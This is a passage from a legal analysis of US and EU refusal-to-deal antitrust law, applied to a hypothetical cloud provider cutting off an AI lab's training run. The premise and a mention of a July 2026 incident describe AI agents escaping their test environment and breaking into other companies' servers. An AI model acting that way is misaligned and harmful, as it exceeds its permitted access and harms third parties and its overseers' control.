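Highlands then tried to create a similar ticket by itself. It offered to buy Aspen Skiing's daily tickets at full price, but Aspen Skiing refused. "We will not support our competition," an official said. Aspen Skiing also refused vouchers that Highlands had backed with money in a local bank. Highlands's share of skiing in Aspen fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury found that Highlands had lost $2.5 million, and the trial court tripled the damages.

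The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict without dissent. Aspen Skiing no longer disputed that it had a monopoly, so the only question was whether it had abused that power. It had ended an arrangement that began when the market was competitive and that skiers liked. It had also turned away paying customers, and the jury could infer that it did so to weaken a rival in the long run. Its business reasons were unconvincing. For example, it called coupons a nuisance, yet accepted them in a joint ticket at another resort. It complained that surveys of skiers were inaccurate, but refused to let Highlands pay a national accounting firm to do the counting.

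The joint ticket also shows that the worry about collusion is real. In 1975 Colorado's attorney general sued both companies, alleging that negotiating the ticket gave them a forum for fixing prices. They settled in 1977 and could keep the ticket as long as each company set its own prices before negotiating the ticket's terms.

### Verizon and the limits of Aspen Skiing

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. In New York, Verizon failed to process many of the competitors' orders. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury under a settlement with the federal regulator, and the state regulator made it liable to the competitors for another $10 million. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of the competitors, then sued Verizon under Section 2.

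The Supreme Court dismissed the claim. Scalia, writing for six justices, described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and explained why Verizon fell outside it. Aspen Skiing had chosen to work with Highlands, which suggested that the arrangement was profitable, while Verizon dealt with its rivals only because the law required it to. Aspen Skiing had also refused to sell to Highlands even at its own retail price. Verizon was reluctant to sell at a price based on cost, which is weak evidence of its motive. Finally, Aspen Skiing already sold lift tickets to the public, but Verizon would have had to build new systems to lease out parts of its network.

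On each of these points, Northgate looks more like Aspen Skiing than Verizon. It chose to serve Calder at a commercial price, and it rents clusters to anyone who will pay. The Court also reasoned that an antitrust case would have added little because two regulators had already dealt with Verizon's failures. Northgate cannot make that argument because no US regulator oversees access to cloud computing in this way.

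### What the lower courts now require

Lower courts have turned the facts of *Aspen Skiing* into a list of requirements. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the appeals court for California, Washington and neighbouring states listed three:

- the defendant ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing;
- the only conceivable reason was to give up short-term benefits for higher long-run profits from excluding competition;
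- the defendant already sells the product to other similar customers.

Qualcomm makes modem chips and owns patents that every phone maker needs. It licensed the patents to phone makers but refused to license them to rival chip makers. A trial judge held in 2019 that *Aspen Skiing* obliged Qualcomm to license its rivals. The appeals court reversed the decision, and by then even the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had brought the case, no longer defended the *Aspen Skiing* part of it. Qualcomm had stopped licensing chip makers because it immediately earned more by charging phone makers, so it had sacrificed no short-term profit. It had also treated all rival chip makers alike.

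*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) made a sacrifice especially hard to prove against a company that sells several products. In 1994 Microsoft gave outside developers early access to some features of Windows 95, then withdrew support for them a few months later. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said the change had delayed its version for the new system while Microsoft's own Office went on sale. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, accepted that Microsoft had ended a voluntary course of dealing, but wrote that to be unlawful its conduct must also be "irrational but for its anticompetitive effect". The evidence suggested that Microsoft had expected to make more money overall as soon as Novell was at a disadvantage, so any harm to Windows sales did not help Novell's case.

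A monopolist that takes a rival's customers immediately therefore has a better defence than one that must wait for them. Northgate could argue that even if it cut off Calder to sell more of its own models, it expected those sales within weeks and so gave nothing up. That argument would look bad in public and would undermine Northgate's claim that it acted for safety reasons.

Raising the price may be safer still. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a firm with no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals need not offer them a price at which they can compete. So Northgate could ask for a much higher rent when Calder's contract is up for renewal. Shulman (2010) wrote in *Refusals to Deal* that this area of law had put rather stringent limits on monopolists at least until *Trinko* and *linkLine*.

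Some courts are more lenient. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), the appeals court in Chicago revived a claim that Comcast had cut off a competitor in cable advertising. It held that a plausible business reason was not enough to dismiss the case at the start, because weighing that reason against the harm required evidence. A lab with a choice of courts might prefer to sue there, because it would have a chance of obtaining Northgate's internal messages before a judge decided whether safety was a plausible reason.

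### Calder's claim under the three requirements

Calder can easily show prior dealing, because Northgate signed a multi-year contract at a price it was happy with. Northgate might answer that the contract always included the suspension clause, so suspending Calder carried out the contract rather than ending it. This answer is reasonable if the suspension lasts a week and Northgate restores service once Calder has fixed its test environment. It gets weaker if months pass and Northgate won't say what Calder must do to return.

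The sacrifice is harder to show because it depends on what Northgate does with the chips. Suppose Calder pays $100 million a month and has 24 months left. If Northgate's running costs stay about the same, the results might be:

| What Northgate does with the cluster | Effect on its revenue over 24 months | Does it look like a sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it idle for six months, then rents it out at the old price | $600 million less | Yes |
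| Rents it out after one month for $110 million a month | $130 million more | No |
| Uses it for its own models | $2.4 billion less in rent, offset by whatever the chips are worth to Northgate | Probably not, if it would otherwise have rented chips elsewhere |
| Suspends Calder but keeps charging for the cluster | No change, if Calder pays | No |

When large clusters are scarce, Northgate can probably find another tenant soon, so its loss would be brief and it might even profit. Aspen Skiing had no such option because empty chairlift seats earn nothing. But if a provider has idle capacity elsewhere and could have served both Calder and the new tenant, turning Calder away cost it money.

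This requirement works badly when a provider suspends service for safety reasons. A provider that stops a run and leaves the chips idle for six months while it investigates seems to be acting on principle, but it has given up a lot of money, as Aspen Skiing did. One that hands the cluster to its own model team the same evening looks much more suspicious but has probably sacrificed nothing. Northgate would do best to document the reason for the suspension and, if it ends the contract, rent the chips to an unrelated customer.

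Even a large sacrifice would not be enough, because its only conceivable purpose must be to exclude a rival. Northgate has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that agents have broken into another company's servers. Whether a court should accept safety as a business reason is a separate question. Northgate may also be able to show that it had little to gain from excluding Calder. If its models account for an eighth of the sales left after Calder's exit, it might expect to win about an eighth of Calder's customers. If Calder's customers were worth $800 million a year in profit, Northgate's share would be $100 million. It would need six years to earn back the $600 million it lost on an idle cluster, so exclusion would be a poor reason for the cutoff. The calculation would be very different if Northgate and Calder were the only two companies with competitive models.

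Northgate still rents clusters to other developers, which would usually favour Calder. Northgate would reply that those developers are not similar customers, since none of them has let agents escape. Its position would be stronger if it refused to rent clusters to any frontier lab, as Qualcomm refused to license any rival chip maker. The requirement of supply to others therefore favours refusing every lab over cutting off one after an incident, though cutting off one does much less harm.

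In variation (a), where Northgate builds no models, Calder has almost no claim, because Northgate gains nothing when Calder leaves the model market unless it owns a large stake in one of Calder's rivals, as some cloud companies do. In variation (b), where Northgate continues its own comparable run, Calder has good evidence of motive, but Northgate could use the freed chips for that run immediately, which makes a sacrifice harder to prove. Variation (c) involves an agreement between providers, so these requirements for a firm acting alone do not apply.

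Variation (d) resembles *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951). A newspaper in Ohio refused to print advertisements for businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise, because the newspaper used its hold over advertisers to take business from a competitor. Calder had given notice that it was moving to another provider. If Northgate cut it off as a warning to other customers, this would hurt the rival cloud company as well as Calder, and would harm competition in computing power. Courts are less forgiving when the only customers a firm refuses are those that also deal with its competitors. Calder would need evidence that Northgate had such a policy, for example threats to other customers, and would still have to prove Northgate's market power.

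### What remains of essential facilities

Calder might also call Northgate's cluster an "essential facility". The doctrine goes back to a 1912 case in which a group of railways controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis, and the Supreme Court made them admit competitors on fair terms. Lower courts later applied it to single firms. *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers’ Relationships* sets out the usual four-part test: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor is unable to duplicate it, the monopolist has denied the competitor access, and providing access is feasible.

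Northgate has clearly denied access, and Calder's eight weeks of training on its machines are good evidence that providing access was feasible. The other two parts of the test are much harder for Calder to prove. Calder cannot build a data centre in time to save the training run, but it may be able to rent one, and courts usually ask whether competitors can do without the facility in the longer term. Northgate is also not a monopolist, since it has only a quarter of the cloud market.

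The doctrine's status is also doubtful. The U.S. Supreme Court did not need it to decide *Aspen Skiing*. In *Trinko*, the Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to recognise or repudiate it. It added that even if the doctrine existed, it would serve no purpose where a competitor already had access. Calder could plead it alongside the ordinary claim at little extra cost, but a judge who rejects one will probably reject the other.

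### Subspace against Amazon Web Services

The closest American case to Calder's concerns Subspace, a startup that sped up internet traffic for online games. Its biggest customer was Epic Games, which runs *Fortnite* on AWS. Subspace needed a direct connection between its network and Amazon's, called peering. According to A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026), Subspace alleged that it agreed in 2019 to carry Epic's traffic in certain regions, and that Epic later wanted to expand to others, including Europe. AWS allegedly delayed and then refused the extra connections, and steered Epic towards its own product, Direct Connect. Subspace also alleged that over the next two years AWS stopped its customers from using Subspace's network at all, and that Subspace lost the Epic contract and closed.

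Subspace sued AWS in Washington State in November 2023, according to Law360's *Subspace Omega LLC et al v Amazon Web Services Inc*. MLex's *Amazon files reply in support of dismissing Subspace's amended US antitrust claims* (2025) describes how AWS replied that the two companies had never had a real course of dealing, and pointed out that its published policy reserved the right to decline free connections and charge for them. Northgate would rely on its suspension clause much as AWS relied on that policy.

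On December 22, 2025, Judge Tana Lin held that Subspace had adequately pleaded a refusal to deal under *Aspen Skiing* by alleging that AWS had withdrawn the connections. She ruled on the complaint alone, so she assumed the alleged facts were true and Subspace had not yet had to prove them. Even so, a clause reserving the right to stop dealing does not guarantee a provider an early victory.

Lin dismissed the antitrust claims anyway. Subspace accused AWS of attempting to monopolise the cloud market, but she found that Subspace had alleged only a general intent to monopolise, not the specific intent the claim requires. She also held that a 40% share was too low to show a dangerous probability of success, because Subspace had not adequately alleged that AWS's competitors would be unable to expand if AWS tried to take over the market. Claims about a narrower market, for speeding up traffic on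 AWS itself, failed most of the *Epic v. Apple* test for locked-in customers.

Calder would face the same obstacles, and its supplier has less market power, since Northgate has only 25% of the computing power for frontier training. However, if Northgate's competitors have booked out their clusters for years and cannot get more chips or electricity, Calder could make an allegation that Lin found missing, that competitors can't expand quickly when Northgate withdraws supply. Northgate would reply that the shortage is temporary. Calder would also have difficulty proving intent, because a message from a Northgate executive about wanting to stop Calder's next model shows a wish to hurt one competitor, and Calder would need evidence of a plan to take over the market.

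Lin gave Subspace permission to amend its complaint, and Subspace did so in January 2026, according to MLex's *Subspace files third amended US antitrust complaint against Amazon Web Services* (2026). The new version concerns the market for hosting competitive real-time multiplayer games. Amazon moved to dismiss that version too. In April, Subspace replied that the difficulty of switching protects Amazon's position in that market, according to MLex's *Subspace says Amazon must face US antitrust claims over cloud computing* (2026). A lab that proposed a market for frontier training could make the same argument.

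The court let Subspace's claims for interference with its business relationships proceed from the start. These claims rest on state law and do not require market power. In Washington, a company can bring one if another firm interferes for an improper purpose or by improper means. If the cutoff made Calder break promises to its own customers, Calder could sue for interference, and the dispute would again be about why Northgate acted.

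A plaintiff who cannot meet the federal requirements may also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Under this law, a court can prohibit a practice as unfair if it violates the policy or spirit of antitrust law, even if it does not violate the letter. Epic won an order against one of Apple's App Store rules this way, despite losing its federal antitrust claims. However, the statute does not provide damages, and California courts have refused to call conduct unfair if it falls within the freedom that *Colgate* protects.

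A claim against a company with a much larger market share can get further. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York allowed the photo and video startup Phhhoto's monopolisation claims against Meta to proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Fend Off Social Networking Services Monopoly Claim* (2026) reports that the claims include the allegation that Meta cut off Phhhoto's access to a tool for finding friends on Instagram. But proof of monopoly can still be uncertain. A different federal judge had decided in November 2025, after a full trial, that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking.

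### Should the duty to deal be stronger?

Many scholars and politicians think American courts have weakened duties to deal too much. In 2020 the Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee recommended that Congress consider reviving the essential facilities doctrine and overriding the decisions that weakened those duties. Bills aimed at large platforms followed, with some Republican support, but Congress did not pass them.

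Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, calls the current standard "virtually impossible to satisfy". He objects in particular to courts requiring proof that the dominant firm sacrificed short-run profit, and argues that the refusals most likely to exclude competitors are the least likely to meet this requirement. *Novell* illustrates the problem. A dominant firm that removes a strong rival may gain customers immediately, and so lose no profit even in the short run.

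Hovenkamp would divide refusals to deal into "primary" and "secondary" ones. Suppose a company builds an expensive satellite network and sells internet access to remote areas. In a primary refusal, it won't let competitors use the satellites to sell their own internet access. In a secondary refusal, it blocks other companies' internet telephone services so that its subscribers must use its own. He would allow primary refusals unless another law, such as patent law or regulation, required sharing, because the company might never have launched the satellites if it had expected to share them. He would treat secondary refusals like tying, where a firm uses its power over one product to make customers take another. The competitor would have to show that the refusal closed off an appreciable part of the second market, but not that the firm had sacrificed profits.

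Under this division, Northgate's cutoff is a secondary refusal. Calder wants to buy computing power and compete in models, not rent out computing power in competition with Northgate. If a court made Northgate serve Calder, Northgate would keep its position in the cloud market and its rent. However, the comparison with a satellite network is weaker when computing power is scarce. A telephone call uses very little of the network, while a frontier training run fills a cluster that Northgate might need for its own research.

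The first argument against a stronger duty to deal is that it would discourage investment. A cluster for frontier training costs billions of dollars, and a company will be less willing to build one if a court may later decide who uses it. This argument is strongest when a competitor demands something the owner never meant to sell. It is weaker for a cloud company, which builds clusters to rent them out and would still receive the agreed price.

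A duty based on past dealing could still discourage firms from dealing at all. In *Olympia Equipment v. Western Union* (1986), Judge Richard Posner rejected the idea that a monopolist must keep helping a competitor once it has started, partly because firms would then be slower to help. A cloud company that also trains models could respond by refusing to rent large clusters to labs, or by offering only short leases. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is already short. If more suppliers offered only short leases, labs would find it harder to plan long training runs and would depend more on their suppliers' goodwill.

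Supervising a remedy could also be difficult. Hovenkamp accepts that secondary refusals can be harder to remedy than ordinary tying, though he thinks the difficulties are rarely prohibitive. An order to restart Calder's run would be harder to supervise than most, because the judge would have to decide which security controls Calder must adopt, who checks them and what Northgate may do if agents escape again. Scalia, quoting the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, warned against orders that require a court to do a regulator's day-to-day work, and this order might require that for as long as the run lasted.

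Even under Hovenkamp's proposal, Calder would not have a good claim on the facts assumed so far. It would no longer have to prove a sacrifice, but it would still have to prove monopoly power. It would also have to show that its removal closed off an appreciable part of the market for models, which is difficult while several other leading labs can still get chips.

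## European Union law: when a dominant supplier must keep supplying

Under EU law, Calder would have to prove that Northgate is dominant, but not that it sacrificed profit. On the market shares assumed so far, Northgate is probably not dominant, which would end the claim. If a court accepted a narrower market in which Northgate is dominant, Calder's prospects would depend mostly on which of two tests applies. Under the stricter test, from *Bronner* (1998), Calder must show that it cannot compete without Northgate's cluster, so a lab with other clouds available will usually lose. In the *Android Auto* judgment of 2025, the Court of Justice dropped that requirement for platforms that a company built for others to use.

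### A dominant firm's special responsibility

In *Michelin* (1983), a case about discounts on lorry tyres, the Court of Justice said that a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to let its conduct distort competition. The firm may therefore have to avoid practices that are lawful for its smaller competitors. A dominant firm cannot defend its conduct by showing that other firms in the market do the same, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026). Northgate would therefore gain little by showing that most cloud providers have a similar suspension clause.

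A dominant firm may still take reasonable and proportionate steps to protect its business. United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, stopped supplying Olesen, a Danish distributor, after it joined an advertising campaign for Dole, a competing brand. The Court held in 1978 that a dominant firm cannot cut off a long-standing customer who follows regular commercial practice and places ordinary orders. United Brands could respond to the campaign, but ending supply was disproportionate to the threat.

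Calder would rely on this in variation (d), where it is moving to a competing cloud. In the basic case, Northgate would answer that a customer whose agents break into another company's servers is not following regular commercial practice. That is a good answer, but Calder could reply that Northgate needed only to stop the tests, because the agents had not escaped from the training run.

### Commercial Solvents and the customer turned competitor

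Commercial Solvents, an American company, controlled the supply of a chemical used to make ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug. Its Italian subsidiary sold the chemical to Zoja, an Italian drug maker. In 1970 the group decided to make ethambutol itself and to stop selling the chemical in the European Community. When Zoja tried to order more, the group told it that none was available. The Commission fined the group and ordered it to resume supply.

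The Court of Justice upheld the order in 1974 but halved the fine. It held that a dominant supplier of a raw material cannot eliminate a customer's competition just because the supplier has decided to enter the customer's business. Zoja had cancelled part of its contract earlier in 1970 because it had found the chemical cheaper elsewhere. The Court thought this made no difference, because the group would have stopped selling once the contract ended anyway. A dominant cloud provider may therefore still break the law if it waits for a lab's contract to expire and then declines to renew it.

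Northgate's position is better than Commercial Solvents' in one respect. The cutoff coincides with a break-in, and it does not coincide with a decision to enter Calder's business, since Northgate was already training models when it signed Calder as a customer.

### Bronner and the newspaper rounds

In the 1990s the Austrian publisher Mediaprint sold nearly half of the country's daily newspapers and ran the only nationwide scheme for delivering them to homes in the early morning. Oscar Bronner, who published the much smaller *Der Standard*, asked Mediaprint to deliver it too, for a reasonable fee. Mediaprint refused. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal is an abuse only if three conditions hold:

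- the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked for access;
- the dominant firm has no objective justification;
- the service is indispensable to that firm's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could not show that the scheme was indispensable. He could sell newspapers by post and in shops and kiosks, even if readers found this less convenient. He could also set up his own delivery scheme, alone or with other publishers. To rule out that option, he had to show that a second scheme would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just that a newspaper as small as his could not afford one.

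This would probably defeat Calder. The European Commission says that an input is normally not indispensable if a substitute exists, even a less advantageous one. Calder already has a smaller contract with another provider, and several companies rent out large clusters. Calder's best reply is that the Commission treats the time needed to duplicate an input as relevant. If competitors had booked every suitable cluster for the next 18 months, Calder would have no real substitute for the present run. Northgate would answer that the Court also counts potential substitutes, including clusters that a company of Northgate's size could build.

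The Court later explained that these conditions are strict in order to preserve incentives to invest, much as Scalia had argued in *Trinko*. A firm is normally free to refuse to share what it built for its own use.

### Slovak Telekom and access on unfair terms

In two linked cases about broadband in Slovakia, the Court limited *Bronner* to actual refusals. Slovak Telekom had a legal monopoly until 2000 and owned the copper wires into people's homes. In 2005 the national regulator required it to let competitors use them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Deutsche Telekom AG v European Commission* (2021). The Commission later found that Slovak Telekom had, among other things, withheld information about its network and set unfair terms. Slovak Telekom and its parent company argued that the Commission should have proved that the wires were indispensable.

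The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) disagreed. The *Bronner* test is strict because a finding of abuse forces the firm to deal with a competitor. If the firm has already given access, an authority that only changes the terms interferes much less with the firm's property and freedom of contract.

This would help Calder if Northgate kept the contract in force but offered to restart the machines only on harsh terms, such as letting Northgate's engineers inspect the unfinished model. Calder could challenge those terms without proving that the cluster was indispensable. Ending the service altogether is harder to classify. Calder would argue that Northgate had already granted access by signing the contract, which still has two years to run. Northgate would argue that an order to restart the machines would still force it to deal with Calder.

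A provider that runs a publicly funded cluster may have even less protection. According to JD Supra's *The fine on Lithuanian Railways*, the Court refused to apply *Bronner* to publicly funded infrastructure that the dominant firm did not own.

### Android Auto

Android Auto, which Google launched in 2015, shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google provides templates for whole categories of apps to save each developer from long and costly testing. At the end of 2018, templates existed only for media and messaging apps, although Google had let some developers build custom apps without one. For navigation, drivers had Google Maps and Waze, both owned by Google.

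In May 2018 Enel X, part of the Italian energy group Enel, launched JuicePass, an app for finding, booking and paying for electric car charging. In September it asked Google to make JuicePass work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying that only media and messaging apps were compatible. Enel X asked again in December, and in January 2019 Google refused again, citing security and the need to use its engineers' time sensibly. Enel X complained to the Italian competition authority, the AGCM. Google published a trial template for charging apps in October 2020, but in April 2021 the AGCM fined Google about €102 million and ordered it to finish the template.

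Castillo de la Torre's *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025) explains that the AGCM had tried to fit its case into *Bronner*. The AGCM reasoned that drivers had no convenient and safe alternative while driving. This strained the meaning of "indispensable", because JuicePass worked on phones and, as Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes, Enel continued to do well without Android Auto. Italy's Council of State, hearing Google's appeal, asked the Court of Justice whether indispensability could cover such a case.

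The Court ruled on February 25, 2025 that Enel X did not have to meet the condition. In *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that *Bronner* is meant to protect firms that build something for their own business. Google had built Android Auto for other companies to use and had already given some of them access. Opening it to one more would not fundamentally change the business model behind it. A refusal could therefore be an abuse even if Android Auto only made the app more attractive to consumers. The Council of State later confirmed the AGCM's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

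### Does Android Auto cover a cloud?

To bring the cutoff under the lighter test and win, Calder would need to establish four things:

1. The *Android Auto* rule covers any infrastructure that a dominant firm built for others to use, including a cluster of chips.
2. Northgate built its cluster for others to use.
3. The rule protects an existing customer as well as a newcomer.
4. The cutoff could restrict competition in AI models even if Calder can rent chips elsewhere.

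The Court's reasoning refers to infrastructure in general and does not depend on apps. Its formal ruling mentions only digital platforms because the Council of State had asked only about those. The European Commission also reads the rule broadly, applying it to any "input", a word it uses for goods, services, infrastructure and data. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues, however, that courts should not extend the rule beyond digital platform markets.

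Northgate's best objection is again that a training run fills a whole cluster, whereas any number of charging apps can use the same template. This is a serious objection to making Northgate find new chips for a newcomer, but it is weaker against Calder because Northgate had already set aside the cluster for Calder's use. The broader reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, though the Court has not yet decided the point for cloud computing.

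The Court treated the access Google had already given to other companies as evidence that Android Auto was meant for others to use. On that approach, a public cloud is clearly meant for others too. Northgate advertises its clusters to anyone who will pay, and Calder was using this one.

However, Mediaprint also delivered one newspaper from outside its group, and the Court still applied the strict test to Bronner, so serving a single outsider is not always enough to avoid that test. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* also discusses how uncertain it is whether a firm built a platform for others. SpaceX's Colossus 1 would be a harder case than Northgate's cluster, because it started as a site for training Grok and was only later rented to Anthropic. A company in that position could say that it built the site for itself and rented it out only while it had no better use for it. Northgate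 might say the same of a cluster it had designed for its own models, and the parties would then argue about whether to consider that cluster or the whole cloud business.

Calder may be able to avoid the strict test because of its contract. Relying on a December 2025 judgment about Lukoil in Bulgaria, the European Commission says the test does not apply where a law or contract limits a firm's freedom to decide who uses the input. Northgate had promised Calder the cluster for two more years. But the same contract allowed Northgate to suspend service for security reasons, so this argument works only if the suspension went beyond what that clause permits. A lab whose contract gives the supplier almost no right to suspend, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does, could make the argument with much more confidence.

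The European Commission published draft guidelines on August 1, 2024, adopted the final text on September 3, 2026 and then withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. In the 2009 guidance, the Commission had said that dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share. The new guidelines use the term "refusal to supply" only when a firm built an input solely for its own use and turns down a request for it. They apply the requirement of indispensability only to such refusals.

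Everything else is an "access restriction", which is an abuse if it departs from normal competition and can exclude or hinder competitors. One example the European Commission says may qualify is disrupting supply to existing customers who compete with the dominant firm, provided they follow regular commercial practice and their orders are not out of the ordinary. Another is withholding an input that the firm developed for third parties. Northgate's cutoff could fit both examples.

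Northgate could argue that the Commission reads *Commercial Solvents* too broadly. In *Bronner*, the Court described the chemical in *Commercial Solvents* as indispensable to Zoja and said that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Zoja. On that reading, an existing customer has always had to meet the strict conditions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission acknowledges that the courts may interpret the law differently. The Commission also softened its position on other points before adopting the guidelines. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that it revised several of the draft's most contentious parts after heavy criticism but did not return to the more economic approach of its earlier guidance.

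Competition law has good reason to treat ending supply more strictly than refusing a newcomer, because an existing customer may have invested in the relationship, as Calder did when it adapted its software to Northgate's machines. The 2009 guidance, since withdrawn, treated termination as more likely to be abusive for a similar reason. The drawback is that firms may become slower to take on customers in the first place, as Posner pointed out in *Olympia Equipment*.

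Calder can win without resolving this dispute. If Northgate built the cluster for others, even a new customer would not have to prove indispensability, and an existing customer can hardly face a stricter test.

| What the dominant provider does | Likely test | Does Calder lose if it can rent elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses access to a cluster it built and uses only for its own models | *Bronner* | Usually |
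| Refuses a new customer on its public cloud | *Android Auto* | Not for that reason alone |
| Cuts off an existing customer on its public cloud | *Android Auto*, supported by *Commercial Solvents* | Not for that reason alone |
| Takes back a cluster it built for itself and rented out for a time | Uncertain | Perhaps |
| Keeps serving the customer, but on unfair terms | *Slovak Telekom* | Not for that reason alone |

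**Harm to competition.** Google pointed out that Enel X and other makers of charging apps had stayed in business and grown. The Court accepted that this could be evidence that the refusal was harmless, but it was not proof, because competition might have grown faster without the refusal. An authority must show, with concrete evidence, that the refusal could exclude, hinder or delay a product that competes, at least potentially, with one the dominant firm supplies or could supply. The dominant firm gets the benefit of any doubt.

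Calder can most easily show delay. If it needs three months to rent another cluster and adapt its software, then finishes the last four weeks of training from its latest checkpoint, its model comes out three months late. If it has also lost its checkpoints, repeating eight weeks of training brings the delay to about five months. Leading labs now replace their models so often that either delay could use up much of the model's commercial life. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority was concerned enough about how quickly AI markets change to order Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competing chatbots while the authority investigated.

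Northgate would argue that customers can still choose among several other leading models. This defence is weaker in the EU than in the United States. The European Commission applies no minimum threshold of harm, and it would not accept that a restriction is harmless merely because the market still has room for a few competitors. But the harm must be more than hypothetical. A one-week suspension that ended when Calder repaired its test environment would probably not meet that standard, though a termination in the last third of a training run might well do so.

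Calder would also have to show that the cutoff was not normal competition. The Commission treats discrimination in favour of a firm's own products as relevant, so Calder's case is stronger in variation (b), where Northgate continues a comparable run of its own. Evidence that Northgate meant to hold back a competitor would also help.

### Refusing for the sake of security

Even if Calder proved all this, Northgate could still try to justify the cutoff. In *Android Auto*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered security because Google had given it as a reason for refusing access. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a firm may refuse access if granting it would "compromise the security or the integrity of the platform" or be technically impossible. If access is merely expensive or difficult to provide, the firm must do the work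 within a reasonable time, though it may charge a fair price.

Under the judgment, the danger has to come from the access itself, given the properties of the particular app. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had recommended reading the exception narrowly. According to McDermott's *Game-Changing Ruling in Google Antitrust Battle*, she would have accepted only circumstances that compromise the platform's functioning and purpose.

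The exception fits Northgate well if Calder's agents reached Northgate's own control systems or the machines of its other customers. In the July 2026 incident, for example, the agents entered the environment of a Modal Labs customer. The exception fits less well if the agents broke into a company with no connection to Northgate's cloud. Northgate could still argue that attackers were using its machines as a base, which may expose its other customers to retaliation or lead other networks to block its traffic. A fear that the finished model might help someone build a weapon is unrelated to the platform's security, so Northgate would need a different justification for acting on it. *Hilti* (1991), in which a dominant maker of nail guns claimed that its competitors' nails were unsafe, is a discouraging precedent for that.

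Northgate would have to put forward arguments and evidence. The competition authority would then have to show that they were unconvincing, taking account of the reasons Northgate gave Calder at the time. Google mentioned security only in its second refusal. Northgate should therefore state the security reason in its first notice to Calder, with the supporting logs. It should also answer Calder's requests to return, because the Court said that a failure to reply may be a sign that a refusal is unjustified.

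The cutoff must also be proportionate. If Northgate could have contained the danger by stopping Calder's agent tests or disconnecting the cluster from the internet, it would have to explain why it also halted the training run. On the first afternoon, it could reasonably say it did not yet know how far the agents had got. That explanation would be much weaker a month later, after an outside security firm had confirmed Calder's repairs worked.

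### What this means for Northgate and Calder

If a court did find Northgate dominant, Calder would have a serious claim even though it has a contract with another provider. Northgate's defence would be strongest for a short suspension that protected its own systems, and weakest if it ended its contract with Calder and gave the cluster to its own model team.

In variation (a), Northgate builds no models, so most of this claim fails because Northgate has no product that competes with Calder's. Calder could try to show that Northgate was about to enter the market, since the Court also counts products that the dominant firm could supply. It might also rely on *United Brands*, because Olesen, the customer that United Brands cut off, distributed bananas and did not sell a competing brand of its own. But United Brands was punishing Olesen for promoting a competitor. Calder would need evidence of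 a similar motive, which it is more likely to have if variation (d) also applies.

In the United States, Calder would have to prove that Northgate had monopoly power, or came close to it, and that Northgate gave up profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude a competitor. In the EU, Calder would have to prove dominance, which requires a smaller market share, and could then win by showing that an unjustified cutoff was capable of holding back Calder's next model.

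## Whether a sincere safety concern is a legal justification

If Calder accepts that Northgate honestly thought Calder's work was dangerous, that would probably end the antitrust case in the United States, because a firm with a real safety reason has not refused to deal only to exclude a rival. An honest belief counts for much less in the EU, where a dominant firm must show that the cutoff was necessary and proportionate. The EU courts have also said that it is normally for public authorities to decide which products are too dangerous to sell.

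### Hilti's nails

Hilti was Europe's largest maker of nail guns for the construction industry. The guns need special nails and plastic strips of explosive cartridges. Two British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti responded by selling cartridge strips to some customers only if they also bought its nails. It refused strips to customers who might pass them on to the two firms, and would not honour the guarantee on guns used with other companies' nails. In 1987 the Commission fined it 6 million ecus (the ecu preceded the euro).

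Hilti said it was protecting the people who used its nail guns. It submitted laboratory reports of defects in its rivals' nails and opinions from lawyers in three countries on a manufacturer's duty of care.

In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, rejected this defence. Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule that Eurofix's and Bauco's nails were dangerous. It explained that official action would have hurt the two firms more than its own methods did. The court replied that the firms would have lost nothing they had a right to if the authorities had banned the nails, and that Hilti would have found it hard to keep making the allegation if they had refused. Because Britain had laws against dangerous products and officials to enforce them, the court held that it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant firm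 to remove products it regarded, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous.

The words "rightly or wrongly" weaken Northgate's case. The court did not decide whether the nails were safe, because its answer would have been the same either way. A dominant firm can therefore lose even if its safety concern is sincere and correct.

Hilti had also conceded that there were less restrictive ways to keep its guns safe. The European Commission (1987) described one in its decision. Eurofix and Bauco held licences under Hilti's patent on cartridge strips, and these required reasonable precautions to ensure that any strips sold for Hilti's guns were safe. The Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

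### Tetra Pak's cartons

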